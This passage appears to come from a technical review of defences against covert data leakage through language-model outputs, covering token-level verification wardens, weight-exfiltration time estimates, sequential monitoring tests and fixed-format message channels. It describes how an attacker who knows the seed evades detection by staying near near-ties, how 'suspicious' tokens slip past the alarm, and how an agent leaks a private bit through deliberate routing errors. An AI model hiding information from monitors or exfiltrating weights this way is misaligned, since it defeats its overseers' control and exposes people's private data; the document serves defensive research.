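A warden is (α, ε)-secure if it rejects at most a fraction α of honest replies and no attacker's chance of winning is more than 1/2^*n* + ε, where 1/2^*n* is the chance of winning with a blind guess.

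The main bound comes from counting. Suppose that, for a given prompt and seed, the warden would accept *N* different replies. The accomplice can then distinguish at most *N* payloads, however clever the code, so:

probability of winning ≤ *N*/2^*n*

The reply therefore carries at most log₂ *N* bits. If the warden accepts four replies and the payload is 10 random bits, the attacker wins at most 4 times in 1,024.

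For a long reply, the warden can add up the number of bits that could be hidden at each position. If 490 of 500 positions have one acceptable token and the other 10 have two, the reply can carry about 10 hidden bits, or 0.02 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues make a rough estimate from similar round figures, but caution that an attacker could look for prompts that produce more near-ties.

The bound also assumes that the records are complete, that the attacker can't predict which replies the warden will check, and that no information leaves by another route, such as the timing of replies. The paper's main description allows an outside attacker to set the seed, but an appendix requires that no attacker can influence it. The stricter requirement seems right, because someone who can choose the seed can choose between replies that would all pass the check.

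### From bits per token to days

Rinberg and colleagues measured how much information could still be hidden in the outputs of four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. Their warden sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if it is plausible given the seed. An implausible token is suspicious if it is among the model's highest-scoring tokens, for example the top eight, and dangerous if it isn't. With a cutoff of eight, a suspicious token can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while a dangerous one can carry about 16 because it could be any token in the vocabulary.

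For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, this reduced the information that could leak to less than 0.5% of the amount possible without verification. The paper's list of contributions gives the false-alarm rate as 0.01%, or 1 honest token in 10,000 that the warden calls dangerous. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻² with no percentage sign, which would mean below 1%.

The time needed to leak a file is:

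days = file size in bits / (tokens per day × bits per token)

The paper's example is a model of 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits, on a system that sends out 1,000 GB a day, or 500 billion tokens at 16 bits per token.

| | Bits per token | Maximum leak per day | Time to leak 1 TB | Tokens needed to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without verification | 16 | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 16 |
| With verification | 0.08 | 5 GB | 200 days | 3,200 |

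The 200-fold improvement is relative to a server that sends nothing but payload, which users would notice immediately. If a simple filter for odd-looking text had already limited the attacker to 1 bit per token, the leak would take 16 days without verification and 200 days with it, a 12.5-fold improvement. The 200 days also depend on the file's size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that an attacker could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller, which would cut the time to between 2 and 12.5 days.

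Verification does little to protect a small secret such as an encryption key, since 3,200 tokens is only a few pages of text.

### An alarm that can run indefinitely

A false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token produces about seven false alarms in 70,000 honest tokens (roughly 250 replies). Rinberg and colleagues leave it to developers to decide how to combine the results for individual tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a test that combines evidence from whole replies. The test has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. By contrast, a monitor that repeated an ordinary significance test after every reply would almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

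The new test uses the size of each mismatch. Rounding can easily reverse a near-tie, but it rarely makes a token win that should have lost by a wide margin. The researchers collect 250 replies from a server they trust. They use half of them to set seven thresholds for the margin, and the other half to make a cautious upper estimate of how often an honest reply contains a mismatch above each threshold.

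Monitoring then works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. For each threshold, an evidence score starts at 1 and changes after every reply. Suppose at most 10% of honest replies contain a mismatch above the threshold, but recent replies suggest a rate of 50%. The monitor multiplies the score by 5 if the next reply contains such a mismatch, and by 5/9 if it doesn't. If the server is honest, the score doesn't grow on average:

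0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1

If half of the replies contain such a mismatch, the score grows by a factor of about 2.8 every two replies on average and reaches 200 after about ten replies.

The monitor raises the alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. This 0.5% is half of the 1% false-alarm probability, and the other half covers the possibility that the initial estimates were too low.

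Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on four models by repeatedly resampling sequences of 250 replies. The test never raised a false alarm. When the attacker didn't know the seed, it detected every attack, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed could stay close to the near-ties, and the results were much more mixed. The table gives the share of these attacks detected within 250 replies, at three leak rates per model.

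| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits per token: 0% | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

The last two models produce more mismatches, some of them large, even when no one is hiding information in their outputs. This makes an attacker's hidden information harder to detect. Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, but four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

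At 0.030 bits per token, leaking 1 TB with the traffic in the earlier example would take more than 500 days. But the 250 replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B could carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also warn that rates this low don't prevent the theft of small secrets.

Their comparison with the 2025 method shows a weakness in the 0.5% limit. They applied the three classes with the simplest possible policy, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. This policy raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest sequences but detected none of the attacks by an attacker who didn't know the seed. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, these attacks leaked an estimated 0.12 bits per token, about 0.75% of 16 bits. They could exceed the limit undetected because their tokens were classed as suspicious, which didn't trigger the alarm. The limit therefore holds only if the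 warden also reacts when suspicious tokens become too common.

The 1% guarantee also holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were during calibration, and if the server was honest then. Calibration is still easier here than for a monitor that reads reasoning traces, because a developer can collect honest replies from a trusted server, but no one can certify that a sample of reasoning contains no hidden information.

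### Seventeen permitted messages

Ordinary text can carry far more information than some messages need. If a receiving program needs only one of *K* instructions, a trusted program can replace each message with a standard version of the instruction it contains. At most log₂ *K* bits per message then get through, however the original was worded.

Pandey and colleagues tried this on their incident reports. The standard versions were the 16 routes and a rejection notice, so *K* was 17 and the limit was about 4.1 bits. The receiving program made the same decisions as before, including the wrong ones, because the trusted program read the route the same way. The decoder that had recovered the private bit in every round was now right 49.95% of the time.

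The limit on private information is much lower than 4.1 bits. When the agent names the correct route, the standard message depends only on that route, which reveals nothing about the private bit if both values are equally likely for every route. Only routing errors can reveal anything more. If ε is the share of messages with an error, then:

information about the private bit ≤ 2ε

The agent made 115 routing errors in 8,192 messages, or 1.40%, so each message could reveal at most 0.028 bits on average. No decoder could have guessed the private bit correctly more than 51.4% of the time. These limits hold even if the agent and its accomplice share a secret key, unlike the results for monitors that only watch messages. An agent can leak more only by making more routing errors, which an Auditor who knows the correct routes can count.

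The limit applies to each message, so it adds up when many messages concern the same private fact. After 36 messages the total exceeds 1 bit, and the bound no longer rules out complete disclosure.

Fixed formats work only when someone can list the possible outputs in advance, which rules out most writing and programming. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explores a way round this. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempts a problem, asks ten yes-or-no questions about its solution and revises it. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, provides only the ten answers, so it can send only 2^10 = 1,024 different messages. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't on its own, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

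Most of this improvement didn't come from Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, its results ranged from 4 percentage points better to 9 points worse than when Opus answered them. Opus had also seen the correct solutions before it answered. The experiment shows that a weaker model benefits from checking its work, but gives little evidence that ten bits can replace a strong model's full reply.

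### When one bit is enough

Limiting the number of bits works well for model weights because a thief needs nearly all of the weights. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that other secrets can take far fewer bits to leak. Whether someone has a particular diagnosis is a single bit, and at 0.08 bits per token, 13 tokens are enough to reveal it. A Sender and Receiver who both know which fact would do the most damage can use all the remaining capacity to send it.

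Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on information also limits harm only if at least one of three things is true:

- The Sender doesn't choose what to leak according to the damage it would do.
- The Sender and Receiver have no shared way of knowing which fact matters most.
- The remaining room is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no fact with even odds.

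A single message in the incident experiment meets the last condition, since 0.028 bits is far less than 1. But 0.028 is an average, and a few people can be seriously harmed even when the average is low. Suppose an agent misroutes 1.4% of all reports, and only when the private fact is true. The average leak is then about 0.014 bits, half the permitted maximum. Anyone who knows the correct routes could still infer the private fact with certainty from each misrouted report, which would expose 140 people in 10,000 reports.
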